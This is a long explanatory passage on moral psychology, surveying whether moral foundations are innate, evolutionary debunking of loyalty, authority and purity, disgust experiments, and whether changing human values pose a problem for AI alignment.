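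On his account, a person has a moral attitude to an act if they are disposed to blame others for doing it and to feel guilt or shame about doing it themselves. Parents create this disposition by punishing a child or withdrawing affection, so that the child comes to feel bad about the act. Humans can also imagine being in someone else's place, which makes them angry on behalf of strangers. They also have feelings about feelings, such as anger at a thief who shows no remorse. Every society has a reason to train children this way, because intelligent animals notice many opportunities to steal and cheat.

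As evidence, Prinz points to psychopaths, who feel little fear or sadness, respond weakly to fear conditioning, and tend to treat moral rules as mere conventions. He thinks they never acquire normal moral attitudes because punishment doesn't affect them in the usual way. That fits his theory, but a nativist could say that psychopaths lack part of an inborn concern for others.

Prinz also doubts that there are inborn moral universals. He thinks nativists who want to establish one must show that a rule is universal, that only an inborn rule plausibly explains it, and that the inborn part is specific to morality. He applies this test to harm, sharing and incest.

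Every culture forbids some harm, but the exceptions can be enormous. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by beheading an innocent person from another village. Prinz concludes that the only universal rule is "don't harm people unless there is a reason to", which he considers empty because societies accept almost anything as a reason. But the rule has some content even if the list of acceptable reasons is open-ended, because people expect a reason for hitting a child and not for whistling. Prinz argues more convincingly that any society has to limit violence to survive, so it would need such rules whether or not they were inborn.

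For sharing, Prinz cites a study of the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Western players typically offer about 45% of the money. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Prinz suggests that they expect less sharing because their small family farms require little cooperation with non-relatives. The result is good evidence that experience affects what offers people consider acceptable. But he also reports that most people everywhere seem to reject extremely unequal offers. We would expect both this shared dislike of very unequal splits and the local variation if people had an inborn first draft.

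Prinz reports that about 20% of couples worldwide are married cousins, and that a large survey found taboos on incest within the immediate family in only 44% of cultures. He accepts that people may have evolved to avoid sex with close relatives, but he thinks societies must do something more to turn that avoidance into a moral rule, since people avoid rotten food without needing a moral rule against eating it. The 44% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may condemn an act that their culture has never forbidden.

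Prinz makes a similar argument against the four foundations that Haidt and Joseph proposed in 2004. He grants that sympathy, respect, anger and disgust are inborn but points out that they all have non-moral uses. People respect great musicians, for example, without feeling obliged to obey them. A society that wants to condemn some sexual practice can liken it to things that naturally disgust people, such as bodily fluids, and teach children to feel ashamed of it. Its members will then seem to have a purity foundation, even though only the disgust was inborn.

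This account is convincing for purity, because disgust at contamination is often not moral. It is less of an alternative to innateness for care and fairness, because Prinz himself thinks that people may be "biologically prone to care about each other" and that an inborn tendency to reciprocate underlies moral attitudes to exchange.

### How a child could work out what a rule covers

Some nativists argue that children know more about moral rules than their experience could have taught them. For example, many rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. Stealing is wrong, but people are not usually to blame for thefts they fail to prevent. Parents rarely explain this distinction to small children. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that children could infer it with the "size principle", which also seems to help them learn words. Under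 this principle, if two rules both fit the examples a learner has seen, the learner should favour the rule that covers fewer cases.

Suppose a nursery has a rule about blocks, and a child is considering two versions of it. The narrow version forbids putting blocks on the floor. The broad version also forbids leaving them there when someone else dropped them. Suppose too that there are four equally common ways to put blocks on the floor and four equally common ways to leave them. If the narrow rule is right, any particular way of putting blocks on the floor should account for one scolding in four. If the broad rule is right, it should account for only one in eight. Each time the child sees someone scolded for putting blocks on the floor, the odds of the narrow rule therefore double:

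odds of the narrow rule = starting odds × 2ⁿ

where n is the number of such scoldings.

| Scoldings for putting blocks on the floor | Probability of the narrow rule, if both start out equally likely |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 97% |

The child infers the narrow rule because nobody has been scolded for leaving blocks on the floor. If that were also wrong, someone would probably have got into trouble for it by now. A single scolding for it would rule out the narrow rule. The child can also infer the wrong rule, for instance if teachers also object to leaving blocks there but seldom notice who walked past one.

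People learn faster than this in experiments. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally breaking a rule to infer that the rule applied only to acting, not to allowing. In the nursery example, one scolding raises the probability to just 67%, so participants probably expected rules to be narrow before they saw any examples.

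That expectation could be inborn, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from other rules. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each will guess the colour of a whole new bag from one marble. In the same way, someone who has learned many rules that forbid only actions will expect the next rule to forbid only actions too. If this is right, teaching people several rules that also forbid allowing something should weaken the expectation more than it would weaken an inborn bias.

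Statistical learning might also explain why some moral rules seem to apply everywhere. Ayars and Nichols's *Rational learners and metaethics* describes experiments in which people treated agreement about a moral claim as evidence that it was universally true. A child who has never heard anyone defend cruelty may therefore conclude that it is wrong everywhere.

Statistical learning can explain how children learn what a rule covers, but not why so many societies have rules about violence, sharing and sex, or why children care about the rules. The learner also has to start with some candidate rules to compare. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people acquire morality through general learning but denies that they do it by this kind of calculation.

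Fu also argues that large language models can engage in moral cognition, and she takes this as further evidence that moral cognition needs no specialized mechanism. Their performance suggests that a general learner can acquire complex moral distinctions from enough human writing. But these models learn from far more moral discussion than any child hears, and much of it was produced by adults who may have had inborn moral concerns. Their performance therefore cannot show that a child's experience would be enough.

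### Learning from reward and punishment

Reward-based theories explain more directly why people care about moral rules. The psychologist Fiery Cushman distinguishes two ways in which people come to value actions. In model-based learning, they imagine the consequences of an action and judge it by those. In model-free learning, the action itself acquires a good or bad value from how it turned out before. Each experience changes the value by part of the difference between what happened and what the person expected:

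new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose hitting starts with a value of 0, each scolding counts as −1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value falls to −0.20 after one scolding, −0.36 after two and −0.67 after five. Hitting then feels bad even when the child isn't thinking about being scolded. A child who stops hitting also never finds out whether the scolding would have stopped, so hitting can keep feeling bad even when it would no longer be punished.

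This would explain why people dislike actions that merely look harmful. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman, Kurt Gray and colleagues, volunteers carried out pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. They knew nobody would get hurt, but they showed more physical stress than people who only watched.

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks learned intuitions can be much more sophisticated than habits. In his view, people's emotions keep adjusting to evidence about others and about what is likely to happen, so a quick moral feeling may reflect years of experience.

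Reward-based theories must assume that some things are rewarding or unpleasant from birth. If those are only food, pain, comfort and approval, then morality is a product of general learning. But if babies also find other people's suffering unpleasant before experience teaches them to, then moral learning starts with something very like the care foundation already in place.

### Is the ability to learn norms inborn?

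People also learn norms that nobody has ever punished them for breaking. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people have an inborn system for learning norms. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) describes it in detail. In their model, one mechanism detects signs that the people around a child enforce a rule, infers the rule, and passes it to a second mechanism. The second mechanism stores the rules and makes the child want to follow them and punish those who break them, whether or not doing so brings any benefit.

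In support, they note that all societies have norms, including those that were long isolated. Normal children know some norms by the age of three to five, and much of the difference between cultures is present by age nine. Children typically acquire the norms of the group they live in, whatever their biological ancestry.

Sripada and Stich are therefore nativists, but their theory does not require five moral foundations. The system they describe can store rules about almost anything, including food, burial and marriage, although they accept that it may favour some kinds of rule.

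The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks culture produces the norm system too. In her account, children inherit only general learning processes, which many animals share. These processes can lead children to comply with norms and punish others, but explicit understanding of rules, as when a child says "that's not allowed", develops through conversation. On this view, children would acquire a specialized ability to handle norms from their culture, as they do literacy.

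Both theories can explain why norms are universal, because people in every society also talk to children about rules. Both can also explain why people follow norms without expecting a benefit, since model-free learning could produce the same behavior. A study of deaf children whose parents do not sign and who start to learn a language late would be more informative. If Heyes is right, these children should be slow to understand rules explicitly, even if they copy and enforce them in practice. An inborn norm system should make the delay smaller.

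### Does every moral judgment involve harm?

Another rival theory keeps an inborn core but reduces the foundations to one. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that people compare every act with the same mental template, a "dyad" made up of someone who intentionally causes damage and a vulnerable victim. People condemn an act more strongly the more it violates a norm, feels bad and seems harmful. Their judgment depends on the harm they perceive. John Harvey Kellogg, the creator of the cereal, condemned masturbation as more disastrous to humanity than plague or war, and the theory implies that he sincerely believed this.

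Schein and Gray compare the foundations to genres of music, which are useful labels but not separate mechanisms. They describe loyalty and purity as values that people hold because violating them seems to lead to harm. Children can learn that an act is wrong by seeing it hurt someone or by hearing that it does. They can also learn directly that it is wrong and then begin to see harm in it, which makes it seem worse.

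Gray and Pratt (2025), in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, restate the theory to give culture a larger role. They argue that people everywhere perceive harm based on intention, causation and suffering, but that what counts as harm depends on the culture. The theory therefore assumes that people can all recognise these elements and have some reason to dislike suffering.

Wasserman and colleagues' ratings of moral stories offer a rough test. One group judged how wrong the acts in the stories were, and others rated how harmful they were.

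| Violation | Wrongness if intentional | Harm to others | Harm to oneself | Both kinds of harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.67 | 6.29 | 4.22 | 10.51 |
| Incest | 3.50 | 4.51 | 5.47 | 9.98 |
| Psychological harm | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.99 | 8.88 |
| Disease-related acts | 2.39 | 2.83 | 5.71 | 8.54 |

Participants clearly saw harm in incest and in acts such as drinking blood, and their ratings of wrongness rose with total harm across the four categories. This favours Schein and Gray. But there are only four categories, and the two kinds of harm could be combined in ways other than adding them. If only harm to others counts, which is closer to the definition of a dyad, psychological harm should be worse than incest, but participants judged it less wrong.

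*Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* presents more direct evidence. People tend to condemn acts that disgust them, but in many cases this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived harm. The acts included gay marriage, various sexual acts and blasphemy. However, Schein and Gray also believe that thinking an act wrong makes people see harm in it. If so, accounting for harm could remove the link even if disgust caused the condemnation, which then caused people to see harm.

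Experiments that change perceived harm avoid this problem. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report 12 studies of whom people see as especially vulnerable. Liberals and conservatives made different assumptions about vulnerability, and these usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did. Changing the assumptions also changed people's moral judgments. This is good evidence that perceived vulnerability affects moral judgment, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

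Moral foundations theorists accept that harm is important but deny that it explains everything. In 2012, Spassena Koleva and Haidt replied to an early version of the harm-based theory by citing Einstein's advice that a theory should not be simpler than the facts allow. "A straw man can never beat a shapeshifter", a later reply to Schein and Gray, argues that they attack a rigid version of moral foundations theory while stretching "harm" to fit any case. Moral foundations theorists also cite studies in which people judge purity violations differently from harm, for example by giving less weight to intent.

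The complaint that the theory stretches the meaning of harm is fair. If damage to a soul or a nation's future counts, it is hard to imagine an immoral act that couldn't qualify. The theory also leaves open why people see harm in some acts and not others. People in many cultures have thought that forbidden sex damages the soul, but few have thought this about sneezing. Disgust might make forbidden sex seem harmful, in which case a purity mechanism could produce much of the moral judgment before people perceive any harm.

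### Where the predictions differ

| Theory | Rules that should be easiest to teach | Moralities that should not last | What changes a morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn first draft | Rules that match a foundation | Those that ignore every foundation | Culture can change the emphasis quickly, but the basic concerns remain |
| By-product of emotions | Rules that existing emotions can support | Those that make social life impossible | New circumstances and new ways of training children |
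| Statistical learning | Rules that resemble ones already learned | None, if children see enough examples | New evidence about which rules people enforce |
| Dyadic morality | Rules whose violation seems to hurt someone | Those that condemn acts nobody sees as harmful | New beliefs about who can be harmed |

The predictions about teaching are the easiest to test. Researchers could give children equal training in two invented rules, one against touching other people's food and one against humming near them, and make sure children find both acts equally unpleasant and equally harmful. If children still learned the food rule faster and condemned strangers more for breaking it, none of the learning theories would easily explain the result. If the difference disappeared once the acts seemed equally unpleasant, the result would favor Prinz's account, and if it disappeared only once they seemed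 equally harmful, it would favor Schein and Gray's.

The absence of certain moralities is weaker evidence for innateness. No society praises random murder, but one that did would soon collapse, whatever its children were born with. Prinz expects far more variety among possible moralities than among possible grammars, and Schein and Gray think people could moralize an unlimited number of values. We cannot tell from records of existing societies whether a value is missing because people cannot learn it or because nobody has had a reason to teach it.

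Moralities can change quickly. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* notes that societies which once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both. Genes cannot have changed enough in that time to explain the shift. But the idea of an inborn first draft does not require genetic change, since a culture could extend the same inborn concern for suffering to more people. It would be more revealing if a concern came back without teaching, for example if children in a community that had stopped teaching respect for rank began to demand it from one another.

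### How much depends on the word "innate"?

Part of the dispute is over definitions. Prinz calls a psychological trait innate only if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to that trait. Graham and colleagues require only that it be organized in advance of experience. The sympathy, disgust and tendency to reciprocate that Prinz takes for granted are innate under the second definition. Whether they make up a first draft of *morality* depends partly on whether sympathy counts as moral before a child can feel guilt.

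Prinz, Schein and Gray, and moral foundations theorists may disagree little about care, because they all believe that people have inborn tendencies that make suffering matter to them. They could still disagree about whether those tendencies evolved to guide behaviour towards others or, as Prinz suggests for distress at another person's scream, to warn of danger nearby.

For authority and purity, the disagreement is more clearly about facts. It is over whether children learn some rules about rank and contamination more easily than their general emotions, beliefs about harm and experience of other rules would predict. Even if children don't, Sripada and Stich could be right that humans inherit a system for learning norms.

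## Does an evolutionary origin discredit loyalty, authority and purity?

Suppose people inherit a readiness to condemn traitors, rebels and the impure. Some philosophers think this would be a reason to trust these reactions less, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, whether or not it is morally right. Others think an evolutionary account of morality supports it. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, calls the two camps pessimists and optimists. Pessimists rely on debunking arguments, which hold that a belief loses support once people learn what caused it.

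### The argument, premise by premise

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the argument a simple form:

- Causal premise: people believe that an act is wrong because they have an intuition that it is, and evolution explains the intuition.
- Epistemic premise: evolution does not track moral truth.
- Conclusion: people are not justified in believing that the act is wrong.

The argument concludes that a moral belief is unjustified, so the act it condemns might still be wrong. Someone who chose their beliefs by tossing a coin would sometimes be right, but would have no reason to think so. The argument also requires that the belief's cause rule out having good reasons for it. According to one medical hypothesis, a painful skin disease led to Karl Marx's views on alienation, but even if it did, he could have later found good arguments for them.

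Debunking therefore works best against beliefs that rest on intuition alone. Purity seems the most vulnerable to it, because the students Haidt and Joseph interviewed felt disgust when purity taboos were broken but struggled to say what was wrong with breaking them.

Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer used the argument against a different set of intuitions. Many people think it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Greene suggested that people evolved an aversion to close-up violence but not to indirect ways of killing, which are relatively recent. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Both conclude that such intuitions are a poor reason to reject utilitarianism.

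The same reasoning applies to the binding foundations, because loyalty, deference and disgust did not have to be morally correct to spread. Loyalty would have helped coalitions win whether or not their cause was just, which may be why soldiers on both sides of a war can feel equally sure that they ought to fight. Deference protected the weak from the strong, however badly the strong behaved. Disgust helped people avoid germs, and they lost little by also avoiding a few harmless things.

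The epistemic premise is plausible for all three, but it assumes that there are moral truths independent of what people value. As Kahane points out, people who reject this assumption can ignore the argument. If loyalty matters only because people care about it, there is no independent truth about its value that evolution could have led us to get wrong.

The causal premise is harder to establish. Debunkers need to show that strong inborn dispositions push people towards the beliefs they want to discredit, and the evidence that concern for authority or purity is inborn is thin. Kahane thinks they don't need to identify the correct evolutionary explanation, or even show that the trait is an adaptation. If concern for purity is a by-product of other abilities, as Prinz believes, the process that produced it was even closer to chance.

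If people learn to value authority or purity instead, a historical argument can replace the evolutionary one. Singer, for example, suggests that people may think as they do about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. So showing that a moral concern is learned would not protect it from debunking.

### Why care and fairness are at risk too

Of the five foundations, care has the best evolutionary explanation and some of the clearest parallels in other primates. The claim that evolution produced our moral intuitions is therefore better supported for compassion than for piety or obedience, and anyone who uses it to discredit purity has to explain why it doesn't also discredit compassion.

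Kahane makes this point by reversing one of Greene's examples. Greene asks whether people can in good conscience ignore distant children just because an accident of evolution left them unmoved by faraway suffering. An egoist could equally ask whether people should make sacrifices for anyone just because an accident of evolution made them sensitive to others' suffering. The same objection applies to egoism, since evolution also explains why people care about their own pain and death.

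The philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce accept that the argument applies to moral beliefs in general, including those about kindness as much as those about loyalty. Darwin had remarked that if humans had evolved to be more like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street argues that believers in objective values face a dilemma. They can claim that natural selection led people to recognize those values, which she finds scientifically implausible, or admit that it shaped people's judgments independently of them, in which case most of those judgments are probably mistaken. She avoids the dilemma by rejecting objective values. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified, but that people may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

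Kahane thinks the general argument has gaps. Values differ so much between and within cultures that evolution is unlikely to explain all of them directly, so perhaps each belief should lose justification in proportion to evolution's influence on it. That standard would not much help someone who wants to discredit only loyalty, authority and purity, because evolution has probably influenced compassion for children more than rules about fasting.

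May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, rejects the argument altogether. He agrees that reproductive success is morally irrelevant but denies that people base their judgments on it. He argues that they condemn cheating because it is unfair, which is a good reason to condemn it. This defence is convincing for fairness, because nearly everyone agrees that fairness matters, but less so for loyalty and purity, because critics doubt that disloyalty or impurity is wrong in itself. May is right, however, that debunkers also need moral assumptions, since without any they could not call an influence on judgment irrelevant.

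### Impartial reason and unfamiliar problems

In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to show that evolution does not discredit the principle that each person's good matters equally, which they took from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Natural selection can explain why people favour themselves, their relatives and partners who return favours, but an animal that helped all strangers as much as its own young would leave fewer offspring. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think people grasp the principle through reason, a general ability that also lets them do higher mathematics, which was no use to their distant ancestors. On this view, evolution discredits loyalty but not impartial concern.

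Kahane had already objected to a similar claim in Singer's earlier work. Kahane imagines a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard is nothing special and that he should count all the blades of grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Similarly, if evolution discredits concern for one's family, reasoning that extends this concern to everyone cannot restore its justification. Impartiality also doesn't determine what is good for people. Utilitarians typically say that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and these beliefs are among the easiest to explain by evolution.

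A defender could reply that people know pain is bad from how it feels. That seems reasonable, but the feeling is an evolved reaction, and others could say they know betrayal is bad in the same way. The case for impartiality over loyalty works only if we already assume that an evolutionary origin doesn't discredit care.

Greene's later argument depends less on where an intuition came from. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Intuitions are the automatic settings, which work well in familiar situations but are unreliable for problems of which people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Loyalty may work well in a hiking party but badly in a dispute between nuclear powers. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene also argued that American social conservatives respect their own tribe's authorities more than authority in general.

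May accepts that intuitions would be unreliable if they were this rigid, but he thinks they change with new information and cultural developments, especially during childhood. He adds that people judging the trolley cases respond mainly to whether the killer intended the death or used it as a means to an end, which many philosophers consider morally relevant. They are not especially sensitive to the pushing itself.

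Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, add that the same mental process can be reliable in one context and unreliable in another. With this change, Greene's argument is more useful but no longer divides the foundations into good and bad ones. Compassion also misleads people about modern problems, for example when one photographed child moves them more than statistics about thousands. And a critic needs some independent idea of the right answer to say that an intuition is mistaken.

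May therefore prefers narrow debunking arguments based on inconsistency. If people object to harming pets but not farm animals mainly because pets are cute, they have a reason to reconsider. Researchers could test loyalty similarly, by describing the same leak of military secrets and changing only which country it harmed. People who called the leaker a traitor in one case and a hero in the other, but could not identify a relevant difference, would have a reason to doubt at least one judgment.

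### Is disgust a moral guide?

In a 1997 essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that repugnance can express wisdom people cannot fully put into words. His examples included incest between consenting adults and eating human flesh, both of which most people are sure are wrong even if they cannot say why. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now accept some things that once revolted them.

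The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks disgust is an especially bad basis for law. She argues that it expresses people's discomfort with their own animal bodies and mortality, which they project onto others. Societies have described Jews, women, gay men and lower castes as slimy, smelly or contaminating, and then treated them as less than human. Daniel Kelly, another philosopher, argues from the origins of disgust. He thinks it evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites, reacts to many harmless things as a precaution, and later became attached to social norms and group boundaries. He concludes that finding something disgusting is no evidence that it is wrong.

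Alexandra Plakias replied in 2013 that such arguments threaten other moral emotions. She thinks moral disgust can track social contamination much as physical disgust tracks germs, because bad behaviour also spreads by contact. Disgust at a corrupt official, for instance, may lead honest colleagues to keep their distance before corruption becomes normal.

This is a good defence of some disgust, but for disgust to be the guide Kass needs, it would have to reveal wrongs that people could not identify without it. People may feel disgust at corruption because they already think it is wrong. May notes that people who become vegetarians for moral reasons are more likely to become disgusted by meat. The history of disgust towards despised minorities suggests that it also leads people to condemn a great many who are innocent.

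### Does induced disgust make people harsher?

Psychologists have tested whether disgust changes moral judgment by inducing disgust through means unrelated to the acts people are judging. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized volunteers to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often", then had them judge stories with or without that word. Other researchers used a foul smell, a filthy desk, or a film scene in which a man searches a revolting toilet for his drugs. Early results suggested that disgust makes people condemn others more harshly.

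*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 such studies, 19 of them unpublished. It measured the effect by d, the difference between the averages of the disgusted and control groups, expressed in standard deviations.

| Results combined | Effect of disgust (d) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published studies | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
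| Unpublished studies | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published studies, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Disgusting tastes and smells | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Purity violations | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Other violations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

An effect of 0.11 is very small. A randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Landy and Goodwin regard even this as an upper limit, because many of the methods may have aroused disapproval as well as disgust. People seated at a greasy desk might be annoyed with the experimenter, and viewers of the toilet scene might disapprove of the drug user.

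Disgust also had no larger effect on judgments of purity violations than on judgments of other violations. This fits poorly with moral foundations theory, which links disgust to purity in particular.

Tastes and smells seemed to be the exception, partly because of a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz. People who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged six acts, including eating one's dead dog, taking bribes and shoplifting, much more harshly than people who drank water (d = 1.09), but the analysis included only 54 people. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, reports 11 repeats of the experiment with 1,137 participants.

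Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.84 out of 7 on average. But wrongness ratings averaged 70.7 out of 100 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. The small difference between the bitter drink and water was statistically significant in one analysis, but disgust cannot easily explain why people who drank fruit punch judged at least as harshly. The original experiment had found a stronger effect among conservatives, but the replications did not confirm this either. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* describes two further samples, totalling 1,412 people, in which disgust had no direct effect, even on people especially sensitive to their bodily states.

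People who are easily disgusted tend to condemn more. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.23 across 72,443 people. But Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may notice other people's poor hygiene more, and that conservatism could contribute to both traits.

These results weaken both Haidt's view that emotion drives moral judgment and the case for debunking purity. If disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, barely affects people's moral judgments, critics cannot dismiss those judgments as products of such disgust. Disgust at the act itself may still matter, but the experiments do not test this. A critic of a particular taboo therefore has to show that people condemn the act because it disgusts them, and that their disgust is not a response to anything morally important.

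### Haidt's defence from welfare

In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt defends the binding foundations by arguing that shared loyalties, respected authorities and sacred values restrain selfishness and sustain the trust on which cooperation depends. He calls a community's stock of such values, norms and institutions "moral capital". He warns that reformers who dismantle it to help one group of victims may leave everyone worse off, including the people they meant to help.

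Haidt cites as evidence Richard Sosis's research on 19th-century American communes. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes still existed, but only 6% of the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol, tended to last longer. This fits Haidt's claim, but demanding communes may have attracted more committed people. A commune can also survive because its members are afraid to leave, so survival does not prove that they were better off.

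The defence also treats loyalty, authority and purity as valuable only for their results. Haidt largely accepts this for public policy, where he favours a version of utilitarianism that gives weight to people's need for cohesive groups. But then whether obedience is good depends on its effect on welfare, and a tradition that makes people miserable no longer deserves respect. Haidt notes that a cult or a fascist state can have plenty of moral capital and use it to harm outsiders. Many conservatives want a stronger defence, because they think treason or sacrilege is wrong even when it does no damage.

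Showing that a belief is useful does not rebut the debunking argument either, since a false belief can hold a group together as well as a true one. It does help people decide which habits to keep, much as Joyce's useful fiction does. This may be enough for a politician deciding whether to abolish a ceremony, but it cannot show that the people who perform the ceremony are right about what it means.

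### Does evolution limit concern for outsiders?

Some writers draw a conservative lesson from evolution instead. They argue that morality evolved to help groups compete, so concern for all of humanity goes against human nature and will never extend very far. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reject this argument in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think hostility to outsiders evolved as a conditional response to signs of danger, such as infectious disease, violence and competition for scarce resources, much as some water fleas grow protective spines only when they detect chemicals from predators.

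If Buchanan and Powell are right, people who grow up in safe and prosperous conditions should more easily extend moral concern to strangers. They point to the abolition of slavery and the spread of human rights, which evolutionary theories about group competition do not readily explain. On their view, moral progress depends on limiting disease, insecurity and poverty, and could reverse if these returned.

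Particular triggers, such as disease, for which the evidence includes comparisons between countries with more and less of it, are less well supported than the general idea. But the argument against a fixed limit does not depend on every trigger being correct, because concern for outsiders has expanded greatly in some societies within a few generations, too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

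Conditional hostility is also easier to debunk than loyalty as a whole, because false claims can trigger it. Propagandists often describe minorities as vermin or carriers of disease, whether or not they pose any danger. Someone who turned against immigrants after reading a false report that they spread an infection has good reason to discount that hostility on learning the truth, and can do so without giving up loyalty to their country.

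## Are human values a fixed target for AI?

If people's loyalties can change with their circumstances and with what they read, AI developers have to decide which version of people's values their systems should follow. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI act according to human values or preferences. Developers usually train a system to maximize a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that this formula treats people's preferences as if they never changed.

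### Three senses of "fixed"

Values could be fixed in the sense of being the same in everyone, stable throughout one person's life, or unchanged across history.

| Sense of "fixed" | What an inborn first draft would imply | What could still vary |
|---|---|---|
| The same in everyone | Nearly everyone starts with the same basic concerns | How much weight people give each concern, and what they count as a violation |
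| Stable in one person | Some concerns are hard to get rid of | Their strength, as people gain experience and change their beliefs |
| Unchanged across history | The starting concerns have changed little in the last few thousand years | Which people and acts the concerns apply to |

There is good evidence that adults' moral values vary over time. The Australian twins' moral foundation scores correlated only weakly with their own scores two years later, though this was partly because of poor measurement. Societies that once accepted slavery also now prohibit it.

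Even a complete list of inborn concerns would not determine what an AI system should do when those concerns conflict. Suppose two people share the care and loyalty foundations, and reporting a friend's dangerous driving does 3 units of good for care and 2 units of damage to loyalty. The person who gives care twice the weight of loyalty scores reporting at 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4 and favours it. The other, who gives loyalty twice the weight of care, scores it at 1 × 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and opposes it.

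Inborn foundations would not establish that humans share a deeper target, as some people think they do. *Broad picture of human values* describes the intuition that everyone shares a utility function, a formula that ranks all possible outcomes, and that it stays the same across lifetimes and cultures while people's stated preferences change. Such a function would have to settle conflicts like the one over the dangerous driver, and studies of infants, primates and twins provide no sign of an inborn answer.

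### Can genes specify values about learned ideas?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI safety researchers, think people learn most of their values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their view. They describe values as "shards", which influence decisions when particular situations activate them. For example, if someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. After many such rewards, the person comes to value the friendship.

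In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner argues that genes could not produce such values more directly. Suppose engineers want to make an AI system value trees by having it maximize the number of trees it believes exist. Before training, they cannot know which parts of its network will represent trees, so they cannot write a program that reads off the number. The same problem applies to genes and the brain. The idea of death forms through experience, and its location in the brain probably cannot be predicted in advance, so genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear.

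Turner argues that genes cannot build detectors for certain thoughts, including the thought that someone is scamming you or has higher status than you. These are very close to the triggers of the fairness and authority foundations. He accepts that genes can use signals that enter the brain at predictable places, for example by connecting the eyes to a detector for cute faces. Betrayal has no particular look or sound, so his argument is a bigger problem for loyalty than for care.

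Turner objects to the suggestion that the same ideas form in roughly the same place in everyone, because people born blind develop a very different layout of brain functions. A circuit that detected the idea of a person by its usual location would miss it in them, so it cannot explain why they care about others.

This is a good reply to one proposal, but commenters on the essay suggested others. One pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees and then learns what its mother looks like. Its genes supply only a rough detector that works well enough at the right time. Another commenter mentioned research suggesting that an inborn tendency to notice snake-like shapes makes people more likely to learn to fear snakes. That could also explain why Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes so much more easily than flowers.

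After one discussion, Turner estimated an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events, and he later lowered this to 3%. Both estimates seem too low if indirect access counts, because imprinting shows that a crude detector can guide learning towards a complex target. He is probably right that genes contain no ready-made idea of betrayal, but moral foundations theory does not need one, because a learning module only has to make some lessons easier to learn than others.

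### Does the heritability of values refute this?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* that Turner and Pope had proposed something close to a blank slate. He argued that genes don't "scan" a heart or a spine either, yet they build both. He also cited twin studies that find genetic influence on political, religious and moral values. He added that heritability often rises with age, whereas it should fall if genes shaped the brain mostly before birth.

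The comparison with the heart fails because genes can build a heart without locating anything the body has learned, whereas a mechanism for punishing cheaters has to recognize cheating, which looks very different in a card game and on a tax return.

The twin studies do not refute Turner and Pope either, because learned values can be heritable, just as reading ability is. Suppose children learn respect for authority from praise, and some enjoy praise more because of their genes. Those children will learn more respect from the same upbringing, and a twin study will find that respect for authority is heritable. Pope replied to Miller that their theory concerns how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values.

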